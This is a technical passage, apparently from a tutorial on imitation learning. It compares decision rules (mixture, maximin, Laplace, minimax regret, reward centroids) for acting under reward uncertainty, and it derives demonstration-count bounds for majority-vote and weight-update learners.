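Remedies that use the data don't help when the recordings omit the context. In the three-state example, the recordings fit the expert's policy and the opposite policy equally well, so the learner has no reason to discard either reward or change its initial probabilities. It can be less cautious only to the extent that it already knew something about the reward.

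## When the mixture and the worst-case policy agree and when they differ

In the three-state example, the uniform mixture earns half of the maximum and no policy can guarantee more, so the mixture is also a worst-case policy. In other problems the two differ greatly, and another policy may even earn more than the mixture under every reward function the learner considers possible.

### When the mixture gives the best guarantee

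Suppose there are n candidates and n possible reward functions, r₁ to r_n. Candidate i earns the full value of 1 under rᵢ and nothing under the others. Suppose also that the successes exclude one another, so that an episode can succeed under at most one of the reward functions, whatever the policy. Then every policy π satisfies

$$\min_i v_{r_i}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_{r_i}(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1n$$

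The n values add up to at most 1, so the lowest can be at most 1/n. The mixture follows each candidate in 1/n of its episodes, so it earns 1/n under every reward function and reaches this maximum.

The successes must be mutually exclusive under every policy, including policies unlike any candidate. The robot with two keys and two attempts to unlock a door can always get in by trying each key once, while the uniform mixture gets in only half the time.

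In the example with four contexts and 24 candidates, no policy can guarantee more than 1/4, because every policy averages 1/4 over the 24 possible reward functions. The mixture earns 1/4 under each of them, so it is again a worst-case policy. The same argument works whenever the mixture earns the same value c under every reward function and, for some weighting of the reward functions, no policy averages more than c.

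Other policies may give the same guarantee. In the three-state example, "always B" also earns half the maximum under both rewards if the contexts are equally likely. But if x₁ occurs 70% of the time in use, "always B" earns 0.7 of the maximum under one reward and 0.3 under the other, while the mixture still earns half under both. The mixture is therefore safer when the context frequencies are uncertain.

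### Unequal stakes

Suppose the successes still exclude one another, but the best attainable value is V₁ under r₁, V₂ under r₂ and so on. A policy's share under rᵢ is its value divided by Vᵢ. The policy's shares add up to at most 1, so the proof above applies to them. The mixture achieves a share of 1/n under every reward function, and no policy can guarantee a larger share.

Another policy may still be preferable if the learner's objective is value or regret instead of shares. Suppose the learner makes one decision between two actions, a and b. Action a earns 1 if candidate 1 is correct, action b earns 0.4 if candidate 2 is correct, and each earns 0 otherwise.

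| Policy | Probability of a | Value if candidate 1 is correct | Value if candidate 2 is correct | Regret if candidate 1 is correct | Regret if candidate 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Worst-case policy | 2/7 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.114 |
| Minimax-regret policy | 5/7 | 0.714 | 0.114 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Highest average value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

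The worst-case policy mostly picks b, the action with less to gain, because this makes its values in the two cases equal. The minimax-regret policy equalizes the regrets instead, so it mostly picks a. Although always picking a guarantees nothing, it has the highest average value over the two cases.

The preference for small stakes can become extreme. If b earns only 0.01, the worst-case policy picks b in about 99% of episodes to guarantee a value of about 0.01. If candidate 1 is correct, the policy then earns only about 0.01 when it could have earned 1.

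Demonstrations don't show how much is at stake, because an optimal expert would behave the same way if its reward function were multiplied by ten. The figure of 0.4 must therefore come from someone who knows the task. Without such knowledge, the learner could rescale the reward functions so that the best attainable value is 1 under each. The worst-case policy and the minimax-regret policy would then both pick each action half the time, as the mixture does. But rescaling may treat a late parcel under one reward function as seriously as an injury under another.

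### Duplicate candidates

The mixture depends on how many candidates recommend each behaviour. Suppose two of three candidates go left at the only decision that matters, and the third goes right. One direction earns 1 and the other 0. The mixture goes left with probability 2/3, so it guarantees an expected reward of only 1/3. The worst-case policy goes each way half the time and guarantees 1/2.

Policies that differ only in unvisited states can distort the count much more. Suppose every state has four actions and the demonstrations are consistent with two experts. The expert who goes left has one unvisited state, and the expert who goes right has three. The candidate set then contains 4 versions of the left-going expert and 64 of the right-going one. A policy drawn uniformly from this set goes left with probability 4/68, or about 0.06, although the learner has no evidence against going left.

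Counting behaviours instead of policies, as an earlier section recommended, removes these duplicates, but it still counts candidates separately when their behaviour differs only in ways that don't affect the reward. For example, two candidates may carry the parcel along the same route but in different hands. To merge them, the learner has to know that no reward function in the class depends on the hand. It can then treat candidates as duplicates if they earn the same value under every reward function in the class. The learner therefore needs a reward class to count the candidates properly, even though it may have chosen the mixture to avoid specifying one.

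Counts are informative if many independent teachers go left and few go right, or if the learner has sampled candidates in proportion to their probability. In those cases, merging candidates without keeping the counts throws away evidence. The counts in a list of every candidate that fits the demonstrations carry no such information.

### A compromise that no expert chose

Suppose there are two candidates, and each earns 100 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The mixture earns 50 either way. If a third action earns 70 either way, the learner should take it. This raises the guaranteed value from 50 to 70 and lowers the worst-case regret from 50 to 30. The mixture never takes the third action because neither candidate does.

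But the expert never took the third action, so the learner can infer little about its value from the demonstrations. If the expert was optimal, the third action earns at most 100, but the data are also consistent with it earning 0. It earns 0 under the reward function from the proof by Tennenholtz and colleagues, which rewards only copying a chosen candidate. If the reward class contains such a function for each candidate, the third action guarantees nothing and the mixture is again a worst-case policy. More generally, the third action improves on the mixture's guarantee only if the learner knows that it is worth more than 50.

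This knowledge can come from the structure of the reward. If the reward is a weighted average of speed and distance from other cars, a driving style that scores 70 on both earns 70 under any weights. The knowledge can also come from direct observation. Huang and colleagues let the learner add inequalities to its description of the reward, such as that a particular policy earns more than some threshold. Here, observing that the third action earns at least 60 would be enough.

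### The case for equal probabilities

Decision theorists studied this kind of choice long before imitation learning existed. They use a table with a row for each option and a column for each "state of nature" that might be true. For the learner, each row is a policy, each column is a possible reward function, and each entry is the policy's value under that reward function. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) compares the main rules for choosing a row with no idea which column is true.

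The Laplace rule treats all columns as equally likely and picks the row with the highest average. Luce and Raiffa report a proof by the statistician Herman Chernoff that this is the only rule that meets certain conditions. One is that the rule never picks a row if another is at least as good in every column and better in one. Another is that adding rows never turns a rejected row into a chosen one. A third is that renumbering the columns doesn't change the choice.

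Like BROIL at λ = 1, Laplace's rule averages over reward functions, so it always picks a in the unequal-stakes example. When stakes are equal and only one candidate can succeed under each reward function, the mixture and each candidate all average 1/n. Someone who considers the reward functions equally probable therefore has no reason to randomise in that case, because the mixture's only advantage is its guarantee.

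The best-known objection to Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on how finely someone divides the columns. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one option earns 8 or 2 and another earns 1 or 7. With two equally likely columns, the options average 5 and 4, so the rule picks the first. Splitting the second column into two identical ones changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the rule picks the second. A learner could cause the same reversal by listing one reward function twice.

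Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule is sensitive to such splits. His proof uses three options:

| Option | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that only o₁ and o₂ are available. Columns 2 and 3 are then identical, so if splitting a column makes no difference, the learner can merge them. This leaves o₁ with 2 and 1 and o₂ with 1 and 2, so the two options are equally good by symmetry. Adding o₃ shouldn't change that. But o₂ and o₃ are also equally good, because swapping columns 1 and 3 turns one into the other. So o₁ and o₃ are equally good, even though o₃ is better in column 2 and no worse in the others.

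Every rule therefore has some fault, but some faults are worse than others. If only the lowest values count, o₁ and o₃ tie at 1. A learner that plans for the worst case can break the tie by discarding o₁, but then its comparison of o₁ with o₂ depends on whether o₃ is available. This is a smaller fault than reversing a clear preference because someone listed the same reward function twice.

### The case for the worst case

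The worst-case policy follows Abraham Wald's maximin rule. The rule needs no probabilities, and listing a reward function twice doesn't affect the choice because the minimum stays the same. Luce and Raiffa describe the rule as very conservative, in a setting where conservatism might make sense. They warn against justifying it by imagining nature as an opponent, because nature, unlike a real opponent, has no reason to choose the state that hurts the decision-maker most.

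The standard objection to Wald's rule compares an option that earns 0 or 100 with one that earns 1 in both columns. The rule picks the sure 1, and would still do so if the sure amount were 0.00001 and the 100 were a million. Critics find this unreasonable when nobody is working against the decision maker. The best reply is that refusing the gamble can be sensible if 0 stands for an accident and 1 for a safe but slow journey, but then the table should show how much worse the accident is.

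A learner that plans for the worst case may also have no reason to learn more. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, recounts the statistician Leonard Savage's objection that someone who plans this way might ignore even extensive data. Suppose that under one possible reward function, no policy can earn more than 0.1. Once the learner has a policy that guarantees 0.1, data about the other reward functions cannot raise the guarantee while that one remains possible. Savage suggested minimising the largest regret instead, but Sadler notes that Giovanni Parmigiani later found the same flaw in that rule.

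### The case for regret

The argument for regret is clearest with a bonus that doesn't depend on the choice. In the unequal-stakes example, suppose every policy receives an extra 1 if candidate 2 is correct. The bonus favors neither action, yet the worst-case policy switches from mostly b to always a, because only candidate 1's reward can now give a value below 1. The regrets don't change, so the minimax-regret policy still picks a with probability 5/7.

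Luce and Raiffa also give the case against ignoring the bonus. A slightly pessimistic person may focus more on the less favourable column, and a bonus can change which column that is. A learner that needs to avoid low values can reasonably disregard candidate 2's reward once every policy does well under it, but the bonus is irrelevant to a learner that wants to lose as little as possible through its own choice.

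TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the regret rule to elected decision-makers who may have to justify a choice afterwards. A robot's designer may likewise have to explain, after a failure, how much better another policy could have done.

Chernoff's most serious objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision between the others. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with three options:

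| Option | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Largest regret without A₁ | Largest regret with A₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 10 | 5 | 1 | not available | 9 |
| A₂ | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A₃ | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Without A₁, the rule picks A₂ over A₃. Adding A₁ raises the best attainable value in column 1 from 5 to 10, so the regret of A₂ there also rises from 5 to 10, and the rule picks A₃ instead. Randomising doesn't fully remove the effect. The minimax-regret policy uses A₂ and A₃ in the ratio 4 to 3 before the change, but uses A₃ more often than A₂ afterwards. A robot could therefore change its choice between two existing routes because a third one opened.

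Comparing the options two at a time is one repair, but Luce and Raiffa show that it can produce a cycle in which A₁ beats A₂, A₂ beats A₃, and A₃ beats A₁. For imitation, a better repair is to set the benchmark in advance. If the learner measures its loss against the candidate experts, adding an option doesn't change the regret of the others. Brown and colleagues note that earlier researchers in reinforcement learning favoured regret when a good baseline policy was available, and a competent demonstrator can provide one. If the demonstrator is poor, a policy can have small regret against the candidates and still perform badly.

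The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye have studied a closely related problem in medicine, where the data can't rank two treatments. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) connects Wald's statistical decision theory with the problem that models can only approximate reality. Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients. In a trial of a new treatment, 40% of patients report their results, and three quarters of those recover. The new treatment works for at least 30% of all patients, and for up to 90% if everyone who didn't report also recovered. A larger trial with the same share of missing results would leave the same range.

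Wald's rule gives everyone the old treatment, which guarantees a 50% success rate. Laplace's rule gives everyone the new treatment, because its success rate averages 60% if every rate from 30% to 90% is equally likely. The minimax-regret policy gives the new treatment to two thirds of patients. If the new treatment works for 90%, the remaining third each have a chance of success 40 percentage points lower than they could have had, for an average loss of 13.3 points across all patients. If it works for only 30%, the two thirds who receive it lose 20 points each, for the same average loss.

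### How the rules respond to changes in the problem

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), Milnor studied such rules through axioms, which state how a rule should respond when the problem changes. Luce and Raiffa set out his later results for ten axioms. The table translates the most relevant of these and adds the uniform mixture.

| Test | Laplace | Wald | Savage | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
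| Can listing a reward function twice change the choice? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can a bonus that all policies receive under one reward function change it? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can a new option change the ranking of the old ones? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can listing a candidate policy twice change it? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does the rule avoid an option that another beats under every reward function? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

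The mixture passes several tests only because it doesn't depend on the rewards, and it fails the last test for the same reason, as in the example with the compromise worth 70. It is best seen as a method for cases where the learner can't fill in the table. A learner that can fill it in should check whether another policy does better.

### Using a range of probabilities

Decision makers are rarely completely ignorant of how likely each column is. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for a rule that handles cases between having a single probability for each column and having none at all. The decision maker keeps a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected value over that set. The rule is the same as ordinary averaging when the set contains one distribution, and the same as Wald's rule when it contains all of them. One axiom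 requires that someone who finds two options equally good never finds a mixture of them worse, because the mixture can hedge.

In the unequal-stakes example, a and b have the same expected value if candidate 1 is correct with probability 2/7. A learner that puts this probability between 0.3 and 0.9 should always pick a, even though that range is wide, and one that puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 should always pick b. Only a learner whose range extends to both sides of 2/7 should hedge, picking a with probability 2/7 as the worst-case policy does.

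The tail average that Brown and colleagues use is a rule of this kind. It equals the lowest expected value over all distributions that give no reward function more than 1/(1 − α) times its original probability. At α = 0.95, the learner guards against having underestimated the probability of any reward function by a factor of up to 20.

The designer still has to choose the set of distributions. Luce and Raiffa describe how Savage's school would obtain probabilities from a series of hypothetical bets. In the example, one bet may be enough. The designer chooses between a prize that is paid if candidate 1 is correct and the same prize paid with probability 2/7. If the designer prefers the bet on candidate 1, they believe its probability is above 2/7, so the learner should always pick a. This answer depends on the designer's judgment, and people often give inconsistent answers to a longer series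 of bets.

### Planning for the average reward

Laplace's rule is hard to apply when infinitely many reward functions explain the same expert, because a learner can't give each one an equal share. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* addresses this problem for a learner that must act in a new environment or under new constraints. The paper describes its solution as the "average" policy among those that the possible rewards induce. This is neither the uniform mixture nor the state-by-state average. It is the policy with the smallest average loss over the possible reward functions, weighted by w(r):

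$$\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}v_r(\pi')-v_r(\pi)\Big]dr\;=\;\text{constant}-v_{\bar r}(\pi),\qquad \bar r=\int w(r)\,r\,dr$$

The best attainable value under each reward function doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so it only adds a constant. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value across the reward functions equals its value under the average reward. The learner can therefore compute the average reward, called the centroid, and find the best policy for it.

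In the unequal-stakes example with equal weights, the centroid gives 0.5 for a and 0.2 for b. The best policy under the centroid always picks a, but its worst-case value is 0. In the compromise example, the centroid gives 50 for each candidate's action and 70 for the third action, so the best policy picks the third action, which neither candidate would take. A policy with a low average loss can therefore have either a good or a bad worst case.

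The result depends on the weights, and giving all reward functions equal weight can favour some policies over others. Suppose a robot can stay in one room or move permanently to another, where it can choose between two activities. The rewards for staying and for each activity are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and future rewards count almost as much as present ones. Each of the three rewards is equally likely to be the highest, so moving is optimal with probability 2/3, and the learner assigns that probability to the expert moving before it has seen any demonstration.

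The paper proves that this bias can occur and removes it by choosing a different set of reward functions. It limits the value of the optimal policy and how much worse the other actions can be, rather than the rewards themselves. Every deterministic policy is then optimal for an equally large part of the set in the environment where the expert acted, but this may not hold in the new one.

After rescaling, the resulting centroid for an optimal deterministic expert gives, in every state the expert visits, a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other. In the remaining states, the paper's algorithm gives every action a reward of 1/A, where A is the number of actions. With four actions, each step in an unvisited state earns 0.25 whatever the learner does, so the learner has an incentive to return to states the expert visited and repeat the expert's actions.

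In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers reversed the effect of the arrow actions in the new environment. The centroid policy behaved much like one that matched the expert's occupancy measure as closely as possible, but it gave equal importance to all visited states. The simulations illustrate what the method does but are not evidence that it earns more of the true reward than a cautious policy would.

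The centroid also assumes that the learner knows what the expert did in the states the expert visited, which isn't the case when the context is hidden. In the three-state example, the expert's rule and the opposite rule have different centroids, and averaging them makes both destinations equally good in both contexts. Every rule at A is then optimal for the average reward, including the rule that always fails under the true reward. A guarantee requires some additional reason to hedge, because averaging doesn't provide one.

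### Choosing a rule

A learner, or its designer, can choose in five steps:

1. List the reward functions that remain possible, and merge candidates that earn the same value under all of them.
2. Tabulate the value of each candidate, of the mixture and of any compromise under each reward function. Include a compromise only if something other than the demonstrations limits how bad it can be. Discard any policy that another policy beats in every column.
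3. If the designer can give a range of probabilities for the reward functions, choose the policy with the highest minimum expected value over that range. Check first whether one policy is best throughout the range, because then there is no need to hedge.
4. Without usable probabilities, decide what to guarantee. If low values are dangerous and the reward functions share a meaningful scale, compute the worst-case policy. If the main concern is the loss against a competent expert, compute the minimax-regret policy with a fixed benchmark. If the scale is unknown and the candidates' successes exclude one another, use the uniform mixture of the merged candidates.
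5. Vary the least certain entries in the table. If a plausible change would alter the choice, try to find out more about that entry before deploying the policy.

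## How many demonstrations it takes to match the demonstrator

Collecting more demonstrations can narrow down the possible expert policies, but a learner doesn't always need to identify the demonstrator's policy to perform almost as well as the demonstrator. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this and calculates how many demonstrations the learner needs.

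They study tasks with a single decision. The learner sees a question x and gives one answer y, which earns a reward r\*(x,y) between 0 and 1. Many answers may be right, as a maths problem can have many valid written solutions, and the learner only needs to give one. Their main intended application is supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a language model learns from questions paired with good answers.

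The recordings contain questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution, each with one answer from the demonstrator and no score. A policy's value is its average reward per question. The learner has to find a policy π̂ that, with high probability, satisfies

$$v_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ v_{r^*}(\pi_e)-\varepsilon$$

where π_e is the demonstrator's policy and ε is the loss that the learner can tolerate.

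Matching the demonstrator's value can take far fewer demonstrations than copying its answers. In the extreme case, every answer to every question is right, so any policy earns the full value and the learner needs no demonstrations. Suppose that, in this case, there are 2,000 equally likely questions with two possible answers each, and the demonstrator picked a favourite answer to each question by tossing a coin. After 1,000 demonstrations, at least 1,000 questions have no recorded answer, and the learner can only guess the favourites there. On average, it will differ from the demonstrator on at least a quarter of all questions, but it will still earn the full value.

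### A small class of demonstrators or a small class of rewards

Any guarantee needs some limit on what the learner treats as possible. Researchers often assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set Π. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the true reward function belongs to a small known reward class 𝓡, and they allow any demonstrator. For maths problems, this means describing what makes a solution correct, but not how particular students write theirs.

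A small reward class allows a huge number of demonstrators. If ten questions have three right answers each, there are seven ways per question to choose evenly among one or more of the right answers. A single reward function is therefore compatible with 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) demonstrators of this kind alone.

Conversely, a small set of demonstrators leads to an equally small reward class. For each policy in Π, define a reward function that gives 1 to any answer the policy sometimes gives and 0 to all others. If the learner earns at least 1 − ε under the actual demonstrator's function, then at most a fraction ε of its answers are ones the demonstrator would never give. If the demonstrator is optimal, all the learner's other answers are right, so the learner also loses at most ε under the true reward.

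A method that works for every small reward class therefore also works for every small set of optimal demonstrators, but the converse is false. In this sense, the assumption about rewards is weaker. The argument fails for a demonstrator who makes mistakes, because the constructed reward function would reward those mistakes as if they were correct.

### Maximum likelihood

Suppose a delivery robot serves four offices and can leave a parcel at the desk or at the door. It considers five reward functions possible. Under the first, leaving a parcel at the desk earns 1 in every office, and leaving it at the door never does. Under each of the other four, the door earns 1 in every office, and the desk earns 1 in every office except one, which is different for each function. The first function is the true one, so an optimal demonstrator always uses the desk.

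Maximum likelihood, the standard method in supervised fine-tuning, chooses from a set of candidate policies the one that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. A natural set of candidates contains every policy that is optimal for some reward function in the class. Suppose the robot has seen deliveries in offices 1 and 2. The policy "desk in offices 1 and 2, door in offices 3 and 4" gives the recorded answers probability 1. It is also a candidate, because it is optimal for the reward function under which the desk is wrong only in office 3. Maximum likelihood may therefore select it, although it fails in half of the offices.

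With 10,000 equally likely offices and 100 demonstrations, a policy chosen in this way can fail in at least 99% of the offices. Joshi and colleagues prove that such failures are possible with only two reward functions and any number of demonstrations, provided there are enough different questions. A reward function that accepts wrong answers as well as all the correct ones never conflicts with a correct demonstration, whereas in ordinary classification, where each question has one right answer, a false hypothesis eventually conflicts with the data.

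The learner could use a smaller set that contains, for each reward function, only the policy that chooses evenly among the answers the function accepts. In the office example, the desk-only policy gives each recorded delivery probability 1 and the others give it at most 1/2, so a single demonstration is enough to select the right policy.

But this version favours strict reward functions, and the true one may be less strict. Suppose there is one question, and the demonstrator always answers A. A false reward function accepts A and 99 other answers, while the true one accepts A and 100 answers that the false one rejects. The policy for the false function gives each demonstration probability 1/100, and the policy for the true one gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood selects the false function's policy however many demonstrations there are. That policy is right only 1% of the time, even though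 repeating the demonstrator's answer would always be right.

These results show that maximum likelihood has no general guarantee for small reward classes, not that it usually fails. A trained neural network doesn't choose arbitrarily on new questions, and it may well keep using the desk in new offices. Maximum likelihood does have a guarantee when the set of possible demonstrator policies is small. For 1,000 possible policies, an optimal demonstrator, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, Joshi and colleagues' bound requires about 6,400 demonstrations.

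### Majority vote

Joshi and colleagues analyse their other rules in a harder setting, where the questions come one at a time in any order. The learner answers each question and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator. It isn't told whether its own answer was right, and it can't always tell from the demonstrator's answer, because two different answers can both be right.

The majority rule gives the answer that the most remaining reward functions accept, then discards every function that rejects the demonstrator's answer. If all the remaining functions accept some answer, the rule picks such an answer and is right, because the true function is never discarded. The rule can therefore make a mistake only when every answer is rejected by at least one remaining function. In that case, the demonstrator's answer eliminates at least one function, so the rule makes at most |𝓡| − 1 mistakes.

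The office example reaches this limit if the robot visits the offices in order and breaks ties in favour of the door. In office 1, four of the five reward functions accept the door and four accept the desk, so the robot uses the door and is wrong. The demonstrator's delivery to the desk rules out only one function. The robot then faces ties of 3–3, 2–2 and 1–1 in the remaining offices and is wrong each time, making four mistakes in total. With 999 offices and 1,000 reward functions, it would make 999 mistakes.

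Joshi and colleagues' example doesn't depend on ties. It has two reward functions for each office instead of one, and the rule makes about |𝓡|/2 mistakes. As written, the two functions in each pair are identical, so they don't count as separate members of the class. Adding a question on which they differ, but which never comes up, fixes this.

Majority voting does much better in ordinary classification. When there are two possible answers and only one is right, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. But in the office example, most functions that accept the door also accept the desk, so the mistake doesn't rule them out.

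### The weight-update rule

The third rule, which Joshi and colleagues propose, makes far fewer mistakes. It gives each reward function a weight of 1 at the start and then repeats three steps:

1. Give the answer whose accepting reward functions have the largest total weight.
2. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, set the weight of every function that rejects it to 0.
3. Double the weight of every remaining function that rejects the learner's own answer.

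The second step discards the same functions as the majority rule. The improvement comes from the third step. If the learner's answer was wrong, it was wrong under the true reward function, so the third step doubles that function's weight. The learner doesn't need to know that it made a mistake or which function is true.

The table follows both rules through the four offices, again with ties going to the door.

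| Office | Functions accepting door / desk | Majority rule's choice | Weight accepting door / desk | Weight-update rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 4 | Door (wrong) | 4 / 4 | Door (wrong) |
| 2 | 3 / 3 | Door (wrong) | 3 / 4 | Desk |
| 3 | 2 / 2 | Door (wrong) | 2 / 3 | Desk |
| 4 | 1 / 1 | Door (wrong) | 1 / 2 | Desk |

After the first mistake, the desk-only function has weight 2, which is enough to decide the vote in the other three offices and would still be enough if there were 999 offices.

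The general bound holds because the total weight never increases. The doubling adds the weight of the functions that accept the demonstrator's answer but reject the learner's. The second step removes at least the weight of the functions that accept the learner's answer but reject the demonstrator's. The learner chose the answer accepted by the functions with the most total weight, so the second step removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds.

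The total starts at |𝓡| and can't exceed that. After M mistakes, the true function has weight 2^M, and this can't be more than the total, so

$$2^M\le|\mathcal R|,\qquad M\le\log_2|\mathcal R|$$

With 1,000 reward functions, the rule makes at most 9 mistakes, however many questions there are. The same bound applies to every reward function that accepts all the demonstrations. Like a worst-case policy, the learner guards against all of these reward functions at once, so it doesn't need to identify the true one.

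In the office example, the demonstration in office 1 fits the desk-only reward function and three others equally well, but only the desk-only function's weight doubles, because the learner had neglected that function when it chose the door. The weights are therefore not estimates of how probable each reward function is.

### How many demonstrations this requires

To use the mistake bound for new questions, the learner runs the rule once through m recordings and saves the policy it had before each one. For each new question, it picks one of these m policies at random and uses its answer. Syed and Schapire's algorithm also picks one of its rounds at random.

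Each saved policy was chosen without using the next recorded question, so its chance of a mistake on that question is its average error rate. The m error rates therefore add up, on average, to the expected number of mistakes, which is at most log₂|𝓡|. With 1,000 reward functions, there are at most 9 mistakes, so 900 recordings are enough for an average error of at most 1%. This assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that all the demonstrations are right.

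An imperfect demonstrator calls for a gentler update, because a single bad demonstration would otherwise eliminate the true reward function. The general version of the rule, which also handles rewards between 0 and 1, multiplies each weight by

$$(1+\beta)^{a}\,(1-\beta)^{b}$$

Here a is how far the learner's answer falls below the best possible answer under that reward function, b is the same shortfall for the demonstrator's answer, and β is a step size. With β = 0.5, a reward function gains about 10% in weight when a = 0.4 and b = 0.1. With β = 1 and rewards of 0 and 1, the formula gives the original rule.

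For β up to 1/2, the learner's total shortfall is at most 1 + 2β times the demonstrator's, plus log₂|𝓡|/β. Suppose the demonstrator's shortfall totals 500 over 10,000 questions, and there are 1,000 reward functions. With β = 0.1, the learner's shortfall is at most about 700, or 0.02 more per question than the demonstrator's. The limit is about 1,020 with β = 0.5 and about 1,500 with β = 0.01. A large β exaggerates the effect of the demonstrator's mistakes, while a small β slows learning. To choose β well, the learner needs to estimate in advance how good the demonstrator is.

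Let Δ be the demonstrator's average shortfall per question. Without constants and the term for the confidence level, the number of demonstrations required is of order

$$\frac{\log_2|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\Delta\,\log_2|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

| Demonstrator's shortfall Δ | 1,000 reward functions, ε = 0.01 | 1,000,000 reward functions, ε = 0.01 | 1,000 reward functions, ε = 0.001 |
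|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (optimal) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 22,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 1 (no restriction) | 101,000 | 202,000 | 10,010,000 |

Making the class a thousand times larger only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. The demonstrator's quality matters much more, especially when the target loss ε is small. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε for an optimal demonstrator and 1/ε² for an arbitrary one. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives one answer can't avoid the 1/ε² rate in general.

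The table is useful for comparing cases but not for planning data collection. For 1,000 reward functions, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the published constants give a requirement of more than 20,000 demonstrations from an optimal demonstrator and about 25 million from an arbitrary one. The much smaller figure of 900 for the average error suggests the constants are far from tight.

For comparison, the majority rule's guarantee for an optimal demonstrator requires on the order of |𝓡|/ε demonstrations, which is 100,000 with 1,000 reward functions and ε = 0.01. Joshi and colleagues also believe that Syed and Schapire's algorithm can be adapted to this setting, where it would require on the order of log|𝓡|/ε² demonstrations whatever the demonstrator's quality.

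### Infinite classes and wrong classes

A bound based on the number of reward functions is useless if there are infinitely many. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) instead measure how hard the class is to learn by the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses the questions and the correct demonstrations can force on every deterministic learner. They prove that an optimal rule never makes more mistakes than this, and for a finite class the number is at most log₂|𝓡|.

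The office example shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose there are infinitely many offices, and the class contains the desk-only function and, for each office, a reward function that accepts the door everywhere and rejects the desk only in that office. The robot can use the desk until it sees a delivery to the door, and then always use the door. If the desk-only function is true, the robot never makes a mistake. If another function is true, the desk is wrong in only one office. If the robot makes a mistake there, the demonstrator then has to use the door, which rules out the desk-only function, so the robot can safely use the door from then on. The robot therefore makes at most one mistake, although the bound based on the size of the class is infinite.

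A learner can avoid all mistakes only if every question has an answer that all the hypotheses accept. Pour and colleagues prove that the same condition applies when the learner gets more feedback, either by learning whether its answer was right or by seeing all the right answers. Feedback arrives only after the learner has answered, so more of it can reduce later mistakes but can't prevent the first.

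Feedback matters much more if the class may not contain the truth. Pour and colleagues give an example with one question, three answers and three hypotheses, each rejecting a different answer. In every round, the demonstrator gives a random answer, which is always right. The opponent finds the answer that the learner gives most often, say answer 1. When the demonstrator gives answer 1, the opponent makes it the only right answer. Otherwise, the opponent makes answers 2 and 3 both right.

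The hypothesis that rejects answer 1 is wrong about the right answers in one third of the rounds, while a learner that gives each answer equally often is wrong in 4/9 of them. Over 900 rounds, the hypothesis is wrong 300 times and the learner 400 times on average. Giving answer 1 more often would widen the gap. The learner can't adapt because the demonstrations look equally random whichever answer the opponent targets, so the gap keeps growing with the number of rounds.

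A learner that finds out whether each of its answers was right can do better. Its excess mistakes over T rounds grow at most in proportion to √(T log T), so the excess per round shrinks towards zero. If the learner sees all the right answers after each round, it makes fewer than two excess mistakes on average in this example, however many rounds there are. That figure is low partly because the comparison is lenient, counting a hypothesis as wrong whenever its set of right answers differs at all from the true set.

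Every demonstration in the example is right, so this problem differs from that of an imperfect demonstrator. The right answer to the same question keeps changing, as it would if the demonstrator were responding to something the learner can't observe.

Pour and colleagues also criticise Joshi and colleagues for judging a learner by the best-fitting reward function when none fits all the demonstrations, because that function may accept many wrong answers. A function that accepts every answer fits any demonstrations perfectly, and no learner can fail under it. The criticism is sound when the class doesn't contain the true reward function. It doesn't affect the sample sizes above, because those bounds hold for every reward function in the class, including the true one if it is there.

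### Where more demonstrations stop helping

A reward class for a realistic task may be far too large for the weight-update rule. If a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters computes the reward, log₂|𝓡| can be as high as 32 million. At ε = 0.01, even an optimal demonstrator would have to provide around 3.2 billion demonstrations, again ignoring constant factors. Running the rule is even less feasible, because a direct implementation stores a separate weight for each of up to 2^32,000,000 reward functions. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a practical approximation could compete with maximum likelihood in training language models.

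The theory also covers tasks with several steps if the same actions always have the same effects, because the learner can treat a whole sequence of actions as one answer. When the effects are random, a good policy has to react to what happens, which a fixed sequence can't do.

The sample sizes also hold only if the questions the learner faces in use come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the learner loses at most 0.01 on average against an optimal demonstrator, but a type of question that was rare in the recordings becomes 20 times as common. If all the learner's errors are on that type, its average loss can rise to 0.2. More demonstrations from the old distribution reduce this loss only by making ε smaller, and they provide no guarantee for questions that never occur in that distribution. The mistake bound holds for any sequence of questions, but only while the demonstrator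 supplies a correct answer after each one.

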